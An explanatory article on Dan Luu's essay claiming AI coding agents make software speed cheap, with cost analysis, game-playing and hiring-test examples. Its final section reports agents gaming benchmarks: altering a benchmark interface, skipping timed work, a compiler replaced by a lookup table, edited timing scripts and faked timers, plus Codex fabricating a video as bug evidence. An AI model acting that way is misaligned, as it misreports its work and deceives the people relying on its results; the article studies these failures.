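# Dan Luu's "There's no reason for software to be slow anymore" and the debate over AI and software speed

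## What does the essay claim, and what was it answering?

*There's no reason for software to be slow anymore* is an essay by the software engineer and blogger Dan Luu on how AI coding agents have changed the work of making programs run faster. A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits code files, runs commands, checks the results and repeats until it has finished a task. Luu argues that performance work, which used to require rare skills, now takes so little effort that someone who knows nothing about it can get decent speed out of a program.

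The essay is undated, but Luu cites a blog post of 16 August 2026, and the essay was online by 21 August. wal.sh's *Morning Brief* (2026), a digest of programming feeds, lists it on the forum Hacker News for Saturday 22 August, along with a counter-essay on the forum Lobsters, *There continue to be reasons for software to be slow*. Replies continued into the autumn. In *Software is slow because of bad design, not slow languages*, Goedecke (2026) objected to the wider hope that AI will speed software up by rewriting it in faster languages.

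Luu spent the first decade of his career at Centaur, a small maker of x86 processors, and left in 2013, according to the July 2026 post *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. In the August essay he mentions writing CPU microcode (the low-level instructions that carry out a processor's more complicated operations) and doing CPU verification (looking for errors in a processor's design). He later worked on BitFunnel, a search index for Microsoft's Bing. His blog posts go back to 2013, and many are about measurement: the latency of keyboards, of terminals and of computers from 1977 to 2017, the effect of bloated web pages on people with slow phones, and how latency measurements go wrong. One post lists major errors on the blog, with corrections.

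### The tweet about assembly

The essay opens with Luu's paraphrase of a viral tweet he had seen a few days before, which he neither links to nor attributes. According to the paraphrase, people who complain that language models are causing slow, bloated code will have to admit they were wrong once everything is rewritten in super-optimized assembly.

Assembly language is a notation for the processor's own instructions, with roughly one line per instruction. Programmers seldom write it because it is long and easy to get wrong, and a program written for one family of processors will not run on another. They use higher-level languages instead and leave the translation to a compiler. On a short, heavily used stretch of code, a specialist can sometimes write faster assembly than the compiler produces, but few projects can justify the labour. The tweet is in effect a bet that agents will make that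 labour free. Ronacher (2026) was thinking along similar lines that week in *Fast and Hard Code*, observing that some of the friction that mattered to human programmers does not matter to agents, and that the choice of language now matters much less as a result.

Luu spends one sentence on the bet. He writes that we are "not quite at the point" of wanting everything in assembly, but that something the web developer Nolan Lawson had just said about bugs is becoming more true of performance. He then drops the subject of assembly and keeps the tweet's weaker underlying idea, that slowness in AI-written code need not be permanent because the tools that produce the code can also speed it up.

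A few days before the essay, Luu had described in *The benchmarkpocalypse* a month-long experiment in which an agent built search software. He ended by remarking that specialized code now costs many orders of magnitude less to write. Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon, replied that software tailored to one workload seemed a very likely outcome. Meanwhile, Michael Malis, who is using AI to build a version of the Postgres database called pgrust, had been disputing the popular claim that writing the code was never the hard part. In much of the essay, Luu uses his own laptop to try out what Brooker and Malis had suggested.

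### Speed as a choice

Luu borrows from *You can just choose how many bugs you want now* (Lawson, 2026). Luu refers to it as a point about testing, though Lawson draws at least as much on code review, the practice of having someone read a change before it goes in. In Lawson's experience, agents working on a complex system will find as many bugs as you ask for, including old ones unrelated to the change under review. Finding bugs now takes very little effort, but each fix may still add code, introduce a new bug or make the program harder to understand. Developers therefore have to decide when to stop, and that decision determines how many bugs remain in the product. Lawson expects attention to move from security bugs, which nobody can ignore, to other kinds, including performance bugs.

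Applied to speed, the idea is that a team chooses how fast its program will be by deciding how much agent time to spend optimizing it. Previously, a team without a performance specialist didn't have that choice.

The parallel holds only if the agent has a reliable way to measure success, a condition that is plainer in Lawson's post than in Luu's opening. Lawson's best example is an attempt to have an agent build IndexedDB, the database interface inside web browsers. The agent could work through the official test suite, and a score near 100% was good evidence that the program was correct, because browser makers had spent years adding a test for every odd case they met. Lawson adds that most companies have nothing close to such a suite for their own code. An agent working on speed likewise needs a number to reduce, and that number has to reflect something users would notice. Where nobody has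 built such a measure, whether software is slow is much less a matter of choice than the slogan suggests.

Neither writer thinks that software has improved. Lawson sees no gain in overall polish since AI coding arrived, only more junk, and concludes that people's tolerance for bugs has not changed. Luu had made a similar point in July, writing that a given standard of quality takes less effort to reach than ever, yet software seems worse than ever, which he does not think has to be the case. In a later post, *We should be more ambitious with the software we build*, which was online by 24 October, he wrote that slow software is everywhere, even though its makers advertise it as fast. He contrasted this with the position of people building software, who can now attempt projects that used to be too large. So the claim about speed concerns what a builder who wants a fast program can get. It is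 not a forecast that programs in general will become fast, so the existence of slow programs does not refute it.

### The title and the thesis

The title is a much stronger claim than any Luu defends. Luu's argument for it is in an appendix of the same name, after the experiments.

That argument starts from Luu's long-held view that most programmers have no reason to become experts in performance. He reasoned that programming contains many kinds of expertise, and that neither employers nor the job market especially values this one. He therefore disagreed with performance experts, who like to say that the developers of slow programs are bad at their jobs and should be ashamed. He could see why the widening gap between how fast programs are and how fast they could be looks absurd to an expert. But he thinks the gap between the best possible user interface and the best one he could make by hand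 is just as absurd, and he has no intention of spending years studying to close it.

Luu says a company probably cannot afford to hire a first-rate performance engineer, but it can now afford an AI agent that will beat one on a well-defined optimization problem. He concludes that someone who knows nothing about performance, but is a reasonable user of language models in general, "should generally be able to create software that has decent performance", and that getting decent performance is therefore "no longer a specialized skill".

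Luu judges "decent" against ordinary software, which is a lower bar than the title implies. His agent-built search engine ended up roughly level with the second tier of its kind, and he says this is still extremely good next to the optimization in most code today. The thesis leaves plenty of room for experts to do better. Luu also means it to apply beyond the server-side programs that fill most of the essay. When he added interactive plots to his posts, his pages got slower by the usual measures of loading in a browser, and an agent reversed the slowdown using about 1% of his weekly usage allowance. He admits that his site is very simple, and he offers only his word that the same approach works on complex applications with millions of users.

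Luu still does not think that people whose software is slow are bad and should feel bad. This fits a little awkwardly with the rest of the essay, because the old defence was that the expertise was too hard to acquire, and he now argues that nobody needs to acquire it. If that is right, slow software needs some other excuse, such as a lack of time, a lack of customers who care, or a design that an agent cannot repair by tuning. Luu does not offer one. His argument removes only the excuse of missing skill, which is a narrower claim than the title makes if read literally.

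### The vocabulary of performance work

Both the experiments and Luu's reservations about them depend on a few ideas from performance engineering. The work usually starts with profiling, which means measuring where a running program spends its time, because programmers often guess wrong. The engineer changes the slow part, then compares the program's speed before and after on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. Overfitting is tuning a program so closely to its benchmark that the gain disappears on other inputs. The usual check is a holdout, a second set of tests that the person or agent doing the tuning can't access. If the program gets faster on the benchmark but not on the holdout, the gain was mostly an artefact of the benchmark.

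Most of Luu's examples concern text search. A regular expression, or regex, is a compact notation for a pattern in text. For example, 1[3-9] matches any number from 13 to 19. A regex engine is software that finds the text matching such a pattern. Luu had an agent build a regex engine called FRE. Ripgrep is a fast command-line tool that searches files for a regex, and coding agents use it heavily to navigate code. Luu cares about its speed because his agents run long ripgrep searches that take up a good part of his processor's time.

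An engine can interpret a pattern step by step as it reads the text, or it can first compile the pattern into machine code, which takes time but may then run much faster. Ahead-of-time (AOT) compilation does this before the program or pattern runs, while just-in-time (JIT) compilation does it as the program is running. Compiling is worth the delay for a search that takes several minutes, but not for one that would have finished at once. The distinction between AOT and JIT is somewhat less clear in Luu's ripgrep experiment, because FRE's AOT compiler works in the background while an ordinary search is already running, and the search switches to the compiled version when it is ready.

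### The limits that Luu states

Luu makes his most important reservation in a footnote to the essay's second paragraph. He says the claim that anyone who can type a few sentences can now do performance work is not true in general, because current models are not good enough at benchmarking and experimental design. A human first has to set up either the measurements or a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for the agent. Luu had to do this himself when he built a program to play the board game Azul, because an optimization could change the program's moves as well as its speed, and he needed a sound way to tell whether the result played better. He repeatedly distinguishes bounded problems, on which agents beat good engineers, from open-ended ones, on which they lack the engineers' judgement.

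Luu warns that if you simply tell a model to optimize, it will often do incorrect and really bad things that you have to catch. He does not count this against his thesis, because catching a model's mistakes is part of using one well for any purpose.

This seems too quick, because an agent's mistakes can be hard to see. In the July post, Luu describes asking OpenAI's coding agent Codex in 2025 to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, it produced a video in which the program worked before a certain change and failed after it. The video was convincing, but Codex had fabricated it in an artificial browser environment. Luu found out only because something felt off and he tried to reproduce the bug by hand. Models have improved since, but a false speed gain is at least as easy to miss as a false bug report, and spotting one takes some sense of what a plausible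 measurement looks like. Luu, who had spent years optimizing processors and search indexes, has that sense. He professes to know next to nothing about regexes and started with no knowledge of game-playing programs, so his experiments show an outsider to those fields getting results, but not a newcomer to performance work. The essay's thesis is about that newcomer, a case Luu argues for but doesn't test.

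Luu's remaining caveats are about his numbers. He gave himself half an hour to write the post and clean up the data, and thinks he went slightly over. Several times a figure looked wrong enough that he checked it and found a problem, so he infers that there are others he has not found. His statistics on how agents use ripgrep come from a single laptop, and he does not claim they are representative.

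Luu says he publishes this way because agents have greatly reduced the time he needs to run an experiment and satisfy his own curiosity, while the time needed to make a result rigorous has stayed the same or gone up. Under his old standards, he would have shared most of the experiments with only a few friends. In *Hardly Promethean*, posted on 28 September, Norman acknowledges Luu's qualifications and calls him much more careful than David Heinemeier Hansson, the creator of the web framework Rails. Hansson had recently told a conference that the cost of developing native applications had fallen to almost nothing.

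## Why was so much software slow, and how far has the cost of speeding it up fallen?

Programmers complained about slow software long before language models wrote any of it. In 1995, Niklaus Wirth, the designer of the programming language Pascal, complained that software was getting slower faster than hardware was getting faster. Prokopov (2018), in *Software disenchantment*, blamed an industry that had stopped caring. He supposed for the sake of argument that cars run at about 98% of what current engine designs allow, and said that people accept programs that run at 1% or even 0.01% of the possible speed. His examples included Google's email app Inbox, which took 13 seconds to open a moderately sized email in Google's own browser, and Google's phone keyboard, which took up 150 MB, five times as much as Windows 95. He rejected the usual excuse, "Programmer time is more expensive than computer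 time."

Hillel Wayne thought apathy, whether among developers or their customers, was too simple an explanation for slow software. *Maybe people do care about performance and reliability* (2023), an issue of the newsletter Computer Things, concentrates on the customers. Clerks and receptionists will complain about their slow computers for hours if you let them, and Chrome first won users by being much faster than other browsers. Wayne guesses that people still use slow software because the buyer often isn't the user, slowness shows up only after the purchase, there may be only one or two alternatives, and people have stopped expecting better, but labels this pure speculation. Cheaper programming would not directly change any of these conditions.

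Still, developers and customers can both want speed and not get it if each improvement costs more than it returns. Wayne mentions only in passing that performance is hard. Luu starts his explanation with that difficulty, saying that few people knew how to make software fast and most had no good reason to learn.

A team without the skill to optimize software could not tell how much speed it was missing. The short post *X is justifiably slow* (2024) describes several possible causes of slowness. A program may use a poor algorithm, as when a database query has no index. It may implement a good algorithm poorly, and 10x gaps between implementations of the same idea are common. It may leave most of the hardware idle, which can make heavy computation 100 times slower, or it may do work that nobody needs. From outside, a program with any of these problems looks the same as one that is slow because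 its job is big. People often assume the size of the job is the reason, but according to the post, they have seldom done the analysis to support that.

### The break-even calculation

An optimization pays for itself when

S × L > W + V + M

where S is the yearly saving, L is the number of years the program stays in use, and W, V and M are the costs of writing the faster version, verifying that it still works, and maintaining it. If nobody knows beforehand whether the idea will help, S × L has to be multiplied by the chance that it does.

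Prokopov quotes a tweet from a programmer whose Python program ran once a day and took 1.5 seconds. Rewriting it in Rust, a language that compiles to fast machine code, took six hours and cut the run time to 0.06 seconds. The programmer joked about making the time back in 41 years and 24 days. That figure is right, since six hours is 21,600 seconds and each run saves 1.44 seconds, so breaking even takes 15,000 daily runs.

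Now suppose an agent does the rewriting and the programmer spends five minutes asking for it. The faster program takes 208 days, or about seven months, to save those five minutes. The rewrite could now be worthwhile, but five minutes leaves hardly any time to check that the Rust version gives the same answers as the Python one. If checking takes another half hour, the program needs four years to save the time spent.

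The number of users matters more than any of this. If a thousand people had run that program every day, the time they saved would have made up for the original six hours in 15 days, even without AI. This is why Luu says many optimizations used to be worthwhile only for the largest or most lucrative projects.

Counting seconds can also undervalue speed. On the blog Made of Bugs, an engineer who worked on Sorbet, a tool that checks Ruby code for errors, recalls that programmers at the payments company Stripe greatly appreciated its speed. He argues that people use a tool differently when it is notably fast. At his own job, Luu cut a page in the signup process from 50 MB to 5 MB, and a trial comparing visitors who got the old page with those who got the new one suggested that revenue rose by about 0.5%. The fix was easy and the return was large. Luu thinks his employer probably has many more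 fixes like it to make, which would bring a better return than custom compilers.

The optimizations that really weren't worth the labor before AI were those that offered small gains and were hard to get right. Luu describes considering ideas, while working on processors or search indexes, that he thought would gain 2% but take N person-days to verify. Verification was the obstacle because a clever change to low-level code can fail in rare cases even if it nearly always works. He also passed over ideas that would have taken hours just to test for any benefit.

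Suppose, using invented but plausible numbers, that verification takes ten engineer-days at $1,000 a day, and that the team wants to recover that $10,000 within a year. Ignoring the cost of writing the code and the yearly cost of maintaining it, a 2% saving is worthwhile only if the annual server bill is at least $500,000. Luu suggests that the cost of such work has fallen by a factor of perhaps 1,000, which would lower the threshold to $500.

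| What the team pays to verify a 2% gain | Cost | Smallest yearly server bill that repays it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Ten engineer-days | $10,000 | $500,000 |
| A thousandth of that | $10 | $500 |
| A thousandth of that, plus one hour of an engineer's attention | $135 | $6,750 |

The last row seems to me the realistic one for most companies, where somebody has to read the agent's evidence and approve the change. Even a modest allowance of one hour for that makes up over 90% of the new cost, so the total has fallen by a factor of 74 rather than 1,000. That is still enough to make this 2% worth pursuing for a company with a $50,000 server bill, though it would not have been before.

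### Where the factor of a thousand comes from

Luu estimates that the human time needed for such optimizations has often fallen by a factor of 1,000, 10,000 or 1,000,000, and the money cost by something more like 1,000. He did not time anyone to get these figures. The money estimate compares the metered price of a model's output with the cost of one engineer who wrote several custom compilers for Bing's search index. Luu explains in the companion post that this engineer was then at Partner level, a very senior grade at Microsoft, and was promoted to Distinguished Engineer for the work. Very few people had the expertise to do it, and even fewer also had an employer who would let them.

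The cost of a Partner-level engineer is a fair baseline for compilers inside a search engine. Most slow software, though, would never have had an engineer that senior working on it. Realistically, an ordinary developer would have spent a few days on the problem, or nobody would have worked on it at all. An ordinary developer costs less, so the ratio is smaller, and if nobody would have done the work, there is no ratio to estimate.

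Luu had made much the same objection in July. He had built a system that turns customers' support tickets into proposed bug fixes, and wrote that he could claim a speedup of more than 1,000,000 times, but that the claim would be meaningless because he would never have read every ticket by hand. He compared it to someone who drives 20,000 miles a year and boasts of saving 6,000 hours over walking. The car matters, but without it the person would not have walked that far. The essay on speed, published a month later, gives the millionfold figure without this warning.

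The ratios are lower where Luu gives actual durations. He thinks one data analysis would once have taken two days, and it took about five minutes of his time, a factor of roughly 200 if a day means eight hours. Another would, by his estimate, have taken a couple of days and took perhaps 15 minutes, a factor of about 60. In October, he looked back on a batch of projects that included the regex engine, a modified ripgrep and a version of the Rust compiler that builds his own programs faster. He estimated that someone with his lack of background would have needed a year or more for them, and that he had spent a low single-digit number of hours. That is a factor of about 700, assuming a working year of 2,000 hours and three hours of his time.

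These durations are for whole projects and analyses, while his larger figures were for verifying individual tricky optimizations, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But I put more weight on the durations. He also limits the October estimate to software of "works for me" quality, and says the ratio would be lower for software fit to release to other people.

All of these baselines are guesses, because Luu didn't write a regex engine by hand and no comparable engineer attempted the same projects without an agent. He has a long career to base the guesses on, and when the claimed factor is in the hundreds, the conclusion still holds even if a guess is off by a factor of five. But the guesses aren't precise enough to distinguish a factor of 100 from one of 1,000, and they are little evidence of what a less experienced person would get from the same few hours.

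The cost of a speedup also depends on how often attempts succeed. For the July post, Luu repeatedly had agents optimize a piece of code for WebAssembly, a format that lets browsers run compiled programs. With GPT-5.5 at a high effort setting, 50 runs produced an average speedup of 1%, with a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points. Each run took about 17 minutes and cost about $24. Luu expected that a person working by hand, or giving the agent detailed directions, would do much better. The test is a weak guide to what agents can do now, because he spent only about 15 seconds setting it up and stronger models have come out since. But it does show why the price of a single attempt is the wrong measure of what a speedup costs. At $24 a run, you can afford many attempts, but you then need a way to tell a real gain from a lucky run.

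Speeding up Luu's own web pages was about as favourable a case as one could find. The agent had to improve standard measures such as largest contentful paint (the time until the biggest item on the page appears) and cumulative layout shift (how much the page jumps around while loading). Browsers can report both. The work used 1% of Luu's weekly allowance, which cost him about 50 cents if he was using the $200-a-month subscription he mentions elsewhere in the essay.

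### The Azul program

Luu's most detailed example is a program that plays Azul, a board game in which players take coloured tiles from a shared supply and fill in a grid. He started around the end of 2025, knowing nothing about game-playing programs, and built it with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to Luu's July post, the program was better than any human after about 5 hours of his time, and well ahead of every other Azul program he knew of after about 20. The reigning world champion told him that the program seemed the stronger player and that, with limited time to think, "i stand no chance".

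Game programs play better when they run faster. The Azul program searches possible sequences of moves and uses a neural network to judge the resulting positions, so a faster version can evaluate more positions before it has to move. Luu estimates that each doubling of speed was worth about 100 Elo points, an advantage that gives a player an expected score of about 64%. The gain may be smaller in chess, and he suspects this is because Azul has so few draws. Alsakka (2026) held a small chess network fixed, varied only the amount of search, and found a gain of about 55 points per doubling of search, or an expected score of 58%.

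At Luu's rate, spreading the search over eight processor cores would be worth up to 300 points, or an expected score of 85% against the same program on one core. Real programs gain less because the cores interfere with each other. Ten further optimizations of 10% each would together make the program 2.6 times as fast, which is worth nearly 140 points more. High labor costs used to hold back small gains like these the most, because few people would spend days verifying a single one, even though together they can decide who wins.

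Luu thinks his lead came mainly from optimization of this kind. After reading a thesis that describes the second-strongest program, he judged his own program's AI methods to be only a little better. The rival program ran on a single thread, so it did one thing at a time, though its developer had a cluster of machines for experiments, while Luu worked mostly on a laptop. Luu estimates that the developer also worked on the project for perhaps a hundred times as long as he did.

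Making Luu's program run on many threads would have been a large job by hand. It had a native machine code version and a browser version, and it used two kinds of search that need quite different methods of dividing up the work. Minimax, which assumes that each player always makes the best available reply, used a small, fast network. Monte Carlo tree search, which concentrates on the lines of play that look most promising, used a larger one. A couple of times Luu let the model choose the method, and its reasoning was wrong. He then spent 30 minutes reading about the subject and had Codex rewrite the multithreading. In the past, discovering that you had implemented the wrong algorithm was a serious setback. Here the mistakes took little effort to fix, which may matter as much as the reduction in the work needed to get it right.

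Debugging also takes less work now. When several threads run at once, they finish in a different order each time, so a bug may disappear when you run the program again. The standard remedy is to record enough about each run to replay it exactly. Luu thinks building this by hand would have taken him several days to a week. An agent can do it without anyone exercising judgement, because each replay either matches the original run or doesn't. The agent replays a recorded run, finds the first place where the replay differs from the original, adds logging for whatever caused the difference, and repeats until the replay is perfect.

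Luu says that every approach GPT suggested for the game AI was bad and could not have worked. Measurements of progress could also mislead. He found it easy to make a series of changes that let the program beat all its earlier versions, an apparent gain of 1,000 or 2,000 Elo, without making it any better against humans or programs with a different style. At one stage the program nearly always opened in the second column of the grid. Swapping the columns around partway through some of the training games fixed this, because the program then learned the value of a nearly finished column wherever it was. Penalizing the second column would have hidden the symptom.

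Luu also looked at Azul programs that other people had built, many of them with coding agents. Some of these people had spent more hours than he had and ended up with much weaker programs. As far as he could tell from the instructions one of them left in the code, and from the programs' behaviour, they had measured the wrong things and patched individual bad moves without looking for the cause. This is the closest thing to a controlled comparison in his account. It suggests that, with the models of that time, Luu could achieve much more in 20 hours than someone else could, which counts against the idea that the agent supplies the expertise and the person only has to ask.

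That may already be changing. In July, Luu reported that Anthropic's new model Fable had made the same mistakes as its predecessors, but could work effectively by itself after 15 to 20 corrections. In October, he wrote that Gabriel Cangussu had used Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 to build a program that "demolishes" his, apparently in much less time. When Luu had asked the GPT models to implement a technique from a paper, they tended to produce something that resembled it only superficially, and he had to learn enough about the technique to notice. The newer models have a much better grasp of board game AI. Cangussu's program overtook Luu's within a year, which supports Luu's claim about falling costs better than his original project did.

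### Anthropic's take-home test

The best evidence of how humans compare with AI on a fixed task comes from a test that Anthropic used to hire performance engineers and later made public. Jamie Brandon tried it while preparing for interviews, then had Claude continue from where he had stopped, and Claude got a much better result. Brandon told Luu that he had thought of many of Claude's optimizations too, but that he would never try others "unless I was working on this for weeks". Because Claude had started from Brandon's work, Luu gave the untouched task to an agent, which reached a very similar score. A second agent quickly checked for cheating and found none. Anthropic later offered Brandon the performance job he wanted, yet Luu concludes that Brandon "doesn't stand a chance against a decent model" on a well-defined problem.

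Luu gives no scores, but Tristan Hume, who leads performance work at Anthropic, published some in January 2026 in *Designing AI-resistant technical evaluations*. They come from a test he wrote around a simulator of an imaginary accelerator, a chip for heavy numerical work. Candidates get a slow program that goes through a tree of data and have to make it finish in fewer clock cycles, mainly by handling many values with each instruction and packing several instructions into the same cycle. In the original version, they had four hours and first had to find and fix a bug in the program. They had two hours in the next version. Candidates could use AI, and more than 1,000 people completed the test.

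By May 2025, over half of the candidates would have done better by handing the whole test to Claude. Later that year, Claude Opus 4.5 matched the best score any human had achieved in two hours, and that person had relied heavily on an earlier Claude. In March 2026, Yi tried newer models from companies other than Anthropic (*Trying auto-research with Anthropic's performance engineering take-home test*). Yi gave the agent a file of instructions adapted from another project and typed about five short sentences, several of which just told it to keep going.

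| Clock cycles (fewer is better) | Who or what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2,164 | Claude Opus 4, after many hours | Hume |
| 1,790 | Claude Opus 4.5 in a casual session, about equal to the best human in two hours | Hume |
| 1,523 | GPT-5.4, after about two hours | Yi |
| 1,487 | Claude Opus 4.5, after 11.5 hours | Hume |
| 1,363 | Claude Opus 4.5, after many hours in an improved setup | Hume |
| 1,347 | GPT-5.4, at the end of the same session | Yi |
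| 1,280 | Claude Opus 4.6, continuing from GPT-5.4's result | Yi |
| Undisclosed, but "substantially" better than 1,363 | Best human with unlimited time | Hume |

The figures support Luu's claim for work lasting a few hours but, at least in January, not for work lasting weeks. Yi believed that the best human score still beat even 1,280, though this was a guess because the human score was secret. Several stronger models have appeared since, and the human lead may well be gone. That lead hardly matters for the economics, because a company with slow software was never choosing between an agent and the best of a thousand specialists with unlimited time.

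A bigger reservation is that the test removes most of the work of verification. The simulator counts cycles exactly, with none of the noise of a real machine, and the task has a single number to reduce. Even so, the agent needed an expert's help. During Hume's trial, Opus 4.5 passed the hiring threshold in under an hour, then concluded that the speed of memory made further progress impossible and stopped. Most humans reach the same conclusion. After Hume told it what cycle count was achievable, it thought for a while and found the trick. Someone who knew nothing about performance couldn't have given it that number, and would probably have accepted that the program was already as fast as it could be.

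Hume's first attempt at a replacement test was a problem about rearranging data in a chip's registers without causing delays, based on one of the trickier optimizations from Hume's own work. Opus 4.5 solved it when given more time to think. Hume thought this was because its training data included many engineers struggling with similar problems. The second attempt used puzzles in a tiny, unusual instruction set, and people could still beat the model at those. I think this mildly supports Luu's thesis, since a missing database index and a page that loads too much are very familiar problems.

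Anthropic still wants performance engineers. Hume says their work now looks more like difficult debugging, designing systems, working out how to verify that those systems are correct, and simplifying Claude's code. So by Anthropic's own account, V and M still take up the time of some very highly paid engineers.

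## Can an agent's claim to have made code faster be trusted?

A speedup is easy to verify when a simulator counts clock cycles exactly, as in Anthropic's test. It is harder to verify when measurements are messier, as they were for Luu's regex engine, FRE. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, Luu describes an agent that worked on FRE for more than a month and reported three times that it had beaten the best engine available. He checked two of those reports and found that both were wrong.

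### A month with little supervision

Luu ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a loop with access to rebar, Andrew Gallant's suite of regex benchmarks. He told it not to overfit and otherwise gave it little direction, because he wanted to see what a leading model would do on its own. The goal was to beat the regex crate, Rust's usual regex library, which Luu calls the fastest general-purpose regex engine in existence. The agent took a couple of weeks to roughly match the crate's speed. After a couple more weeks, it reported that FRE was 1.4 times as fast.

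To find out whether the gain carried over, Luu needed tests that the agent hadn't tuned for. Rebar already included the first few collections he looked at, so he couldn't use them. He didn't trust a model to write a new set, and he knew too little about regexes to judge one. He settled on the benchmarks for ripgrep, which Gallant also maintains. They were too big to go into rebar. FRE was 10 times slower than the Rust crate on the tests that finished. On others, its running time grew so steeply that Luu gave up waiting.

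Luu then told the agent that he was judging it on a holdout set, and FRE improved but was still 2.4 times slower. But an agent had put the holdout tests together, and it made little sense to give some of them equal weight. On the tests that seemed to matter, FRE was 4 times slower.

FRE's lead on rebar, which had looked real but overfitted to that benchmark, turned out to be false. Luu discovered this when he spent a minute looking at the results before publishing. He had told the agent to run the tests the way rebar's own repository does, but it had changed the interface between the benchmark and the engine, which allowed FRE some extra optimizations. With the interface restored, FRE was 1.5 times slower than the Rust crate, though still twice as fast as RE2, Google's regex engine.

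Luu let the agent work for a few more hours, and it claimed a lead of 1.28 times. He looked for another minute and found several more cheats. One test counts the matches of the pattern `(?s)^(.*)$` in a text, and FRE returned the count without reading the text. The count was presumably correct, since this pattern matches the whole of any ordinary text exactly once, but the test is meant to time a search, and FRE hadn't done one. Another test requires searching each line separately, but FRE searched across lines. Removing these cheats put FRE behind again. After one more night, the agent claimed to be ahead, and Luu stopped there.

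| Stage | Speed against the Rust crate on rebar | Speed against the Rust crate on ripgrep's tests |
|---|---|---|
| After a month | 1.4 times faster (claimed) | 10 times slower, where it finished |
| After Luu mentioned the holdout | – | 2.4 times slower, or 4 times on the tests that seemed to matter |
| After Luu had the interface restored | 1.5 times slower | – |
| After a few more hours | 1.28 times faster (claimed) | – |
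| After removal of the newly found cheats | 1.4 times slower | – |
| After another night | 1.5 times faster (claimed, unchecked) | – |

The agent kept changing the engine while Luu was writing, so these figures apply only to the versions tested. The choice of machine may also have favored FRE, which had special code for the Arm server's vector instructions, which process several values at once.

### Did mentioning the holdout help?

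Undoing the change to the interface took FRE from 1.4 times faster to 1.5 times slower on rebar, so the change had accounted for a factor of about 2.1. FRE was 2.4 times slower on the holdout, which is only a further factor of 1.6 beyond its result on the repaired rebar, so overfitting was a smaller problem by then than it had seemed. Luu takes this as a sign that mentioning the holdout worked even better than he had first thought.

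The evidence for that is a single run. The agent also had more time to work after the message, and nobody ran a second agent for the same time without the message. In his later essay, Luu says the message told the agent that it was doing poorly on a holdout, which is useful information as well as a warning. He says he has seen the trick work before but hasn't tried enough cases to know whether it generalizes.

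*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) reports a controlled test of a related idea, using coding tasks whose visible tests no correct program can pass. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks. Adding a sentence that announced a review or a recording cut the number to between 6 and 8, and a plain ban on writing special cases for the tests cut it to 1.

The ban did better than the warnings there, while Luu found that a ban on overfitting did worse than mentioning the holdout. A likely reason is that an agent can recognize a special case for a test more easily than it can recognize overfitting, since every optimization fits a program to something. An agent can add a fast path for a pattern in good faith without knowing that the pattern is common only in rebar. Mentioning a holdout gives it a reason to check whether the pattern is common elsewhere.

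### Why an optimizer finds the flaws in its score

Suppose that the score of a program p is

S(p) = V(p) + E(p)

where V is what a user would gain from the program and E is whatever the score gets wrong. An agent that tries three versions and keeps the best will probably keep one with a high V. After trying thousands, it will have come across some with a large E, and choosing by S keeps those just as readily. When real improvements are scarce, as they are against an engine that experts have tuned for years, E is often the easier of the two to raise. A slow web page that nobody has ever optimized offers plenty of V, so cheating should be less of a problem there, although none of the experiments here tests that.

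The clearest example, which concerns correctness, comes from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026). Agents built large programs against visible tests, and the programs were then run on hidden tests that combined the same features. One task was to write a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex first produced a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it compiled the visible test programs with an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. The new "compiler" simply looked up its input in the table and returned the stored result, so it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search software around the agent used only the visible score, so it discarded the real compiler and kept the table.

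Such deliberate exploits were rare in the study. Far more often, the agents wrote features that worked separately but failed in combination. Longer searches didn't reliably close the gap between scores on visible and hidden tests, and in several cases widened it. Adding visible tests of combined features cut the gap on a database task from 35 percentage points to 9, but widened it by 25 points on the C compiler.

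An agent can cheat in more ways on speed than on correctness, because it can tamper with the timing as well as the program. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an agent that had to make a matrix multiplication program run 4 times faster. It read the timing script, cut the number of repetitions from 10 to 2, added 50 milliseconds to the original program's time and barely changed the program itself. It reported a speedup of 5.1 times, of which the edits to the script accounted for 4.7.

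*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) checked agent-written kernels, the short programs that do the heavy computing on graphics chips, and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total. The most common trick, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with less precise numbers than the task required and convert the results back at the end. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions so that they returned false times, 2.5% moved work where the timer didn't count it, and 1.6% saved the right answers during the correctness check and reused them during the timed run.

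Adding an accuracy test to a speed test doesn't always catch a false claim. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents tried to speed up the software that serves a language model's answers. In one submission, GPT-5.3 Codex claimed 118 million tokens (pieces of words) per second, with 6.4 nanoseconds per token, which is about 20 ticks of an ordinary processor's clock. The submission had subverted the speed measurement, yet it passed the accuracy check with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the minimum of 121.6.

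### What a summary score leaves out

Luu's figure of 1.4 was a geometric mean, a standard way to combine speed ratios. With n tests, and r₁ to rₙ as the ratios of the old time to the new one, it is

(r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

Every test has equal weight, so doubling the speed of a test unlike any real use raises the score as much as doubling the speed of a very common search. Gallant calls rebar "a biased barometer" in its repository and doesn't present it as a source of one overall score. Luu admits that he used one anyway. He suggests that a meaningful summary might need two, ten or a hundred numbers, because people use regexes in so many ways.

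Equal weighting also means that cheating on one test can greatly raise the overall score. Suppose an engine runs at 70% of its rival's speed on nine tests but skips the work on the tenth and finishes 1,000 times faster. The geometric mean of its relative speeds is 1.45, so it appears to be 45% faster overall, though it is slower at every search it actually performs. In a suite of 100 tests, the same trick on one test would add only 7%, but an agent that runs for a month has time to find more than one such trick.

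People gamed benchmarks long before AI. Buyers used to compare workstations by their scores on SPEC, an industry benchmark suite, so manufacturers looked for compiler optimizations that would speed up the particular calculations in it. Luu recalls that Sun found a way to make 179.art, one of the 14 programs in SPECfp2000, run 12 times faster. The overall score was a geometric mean of the programs' results, so this change alone raised it by about 19%.

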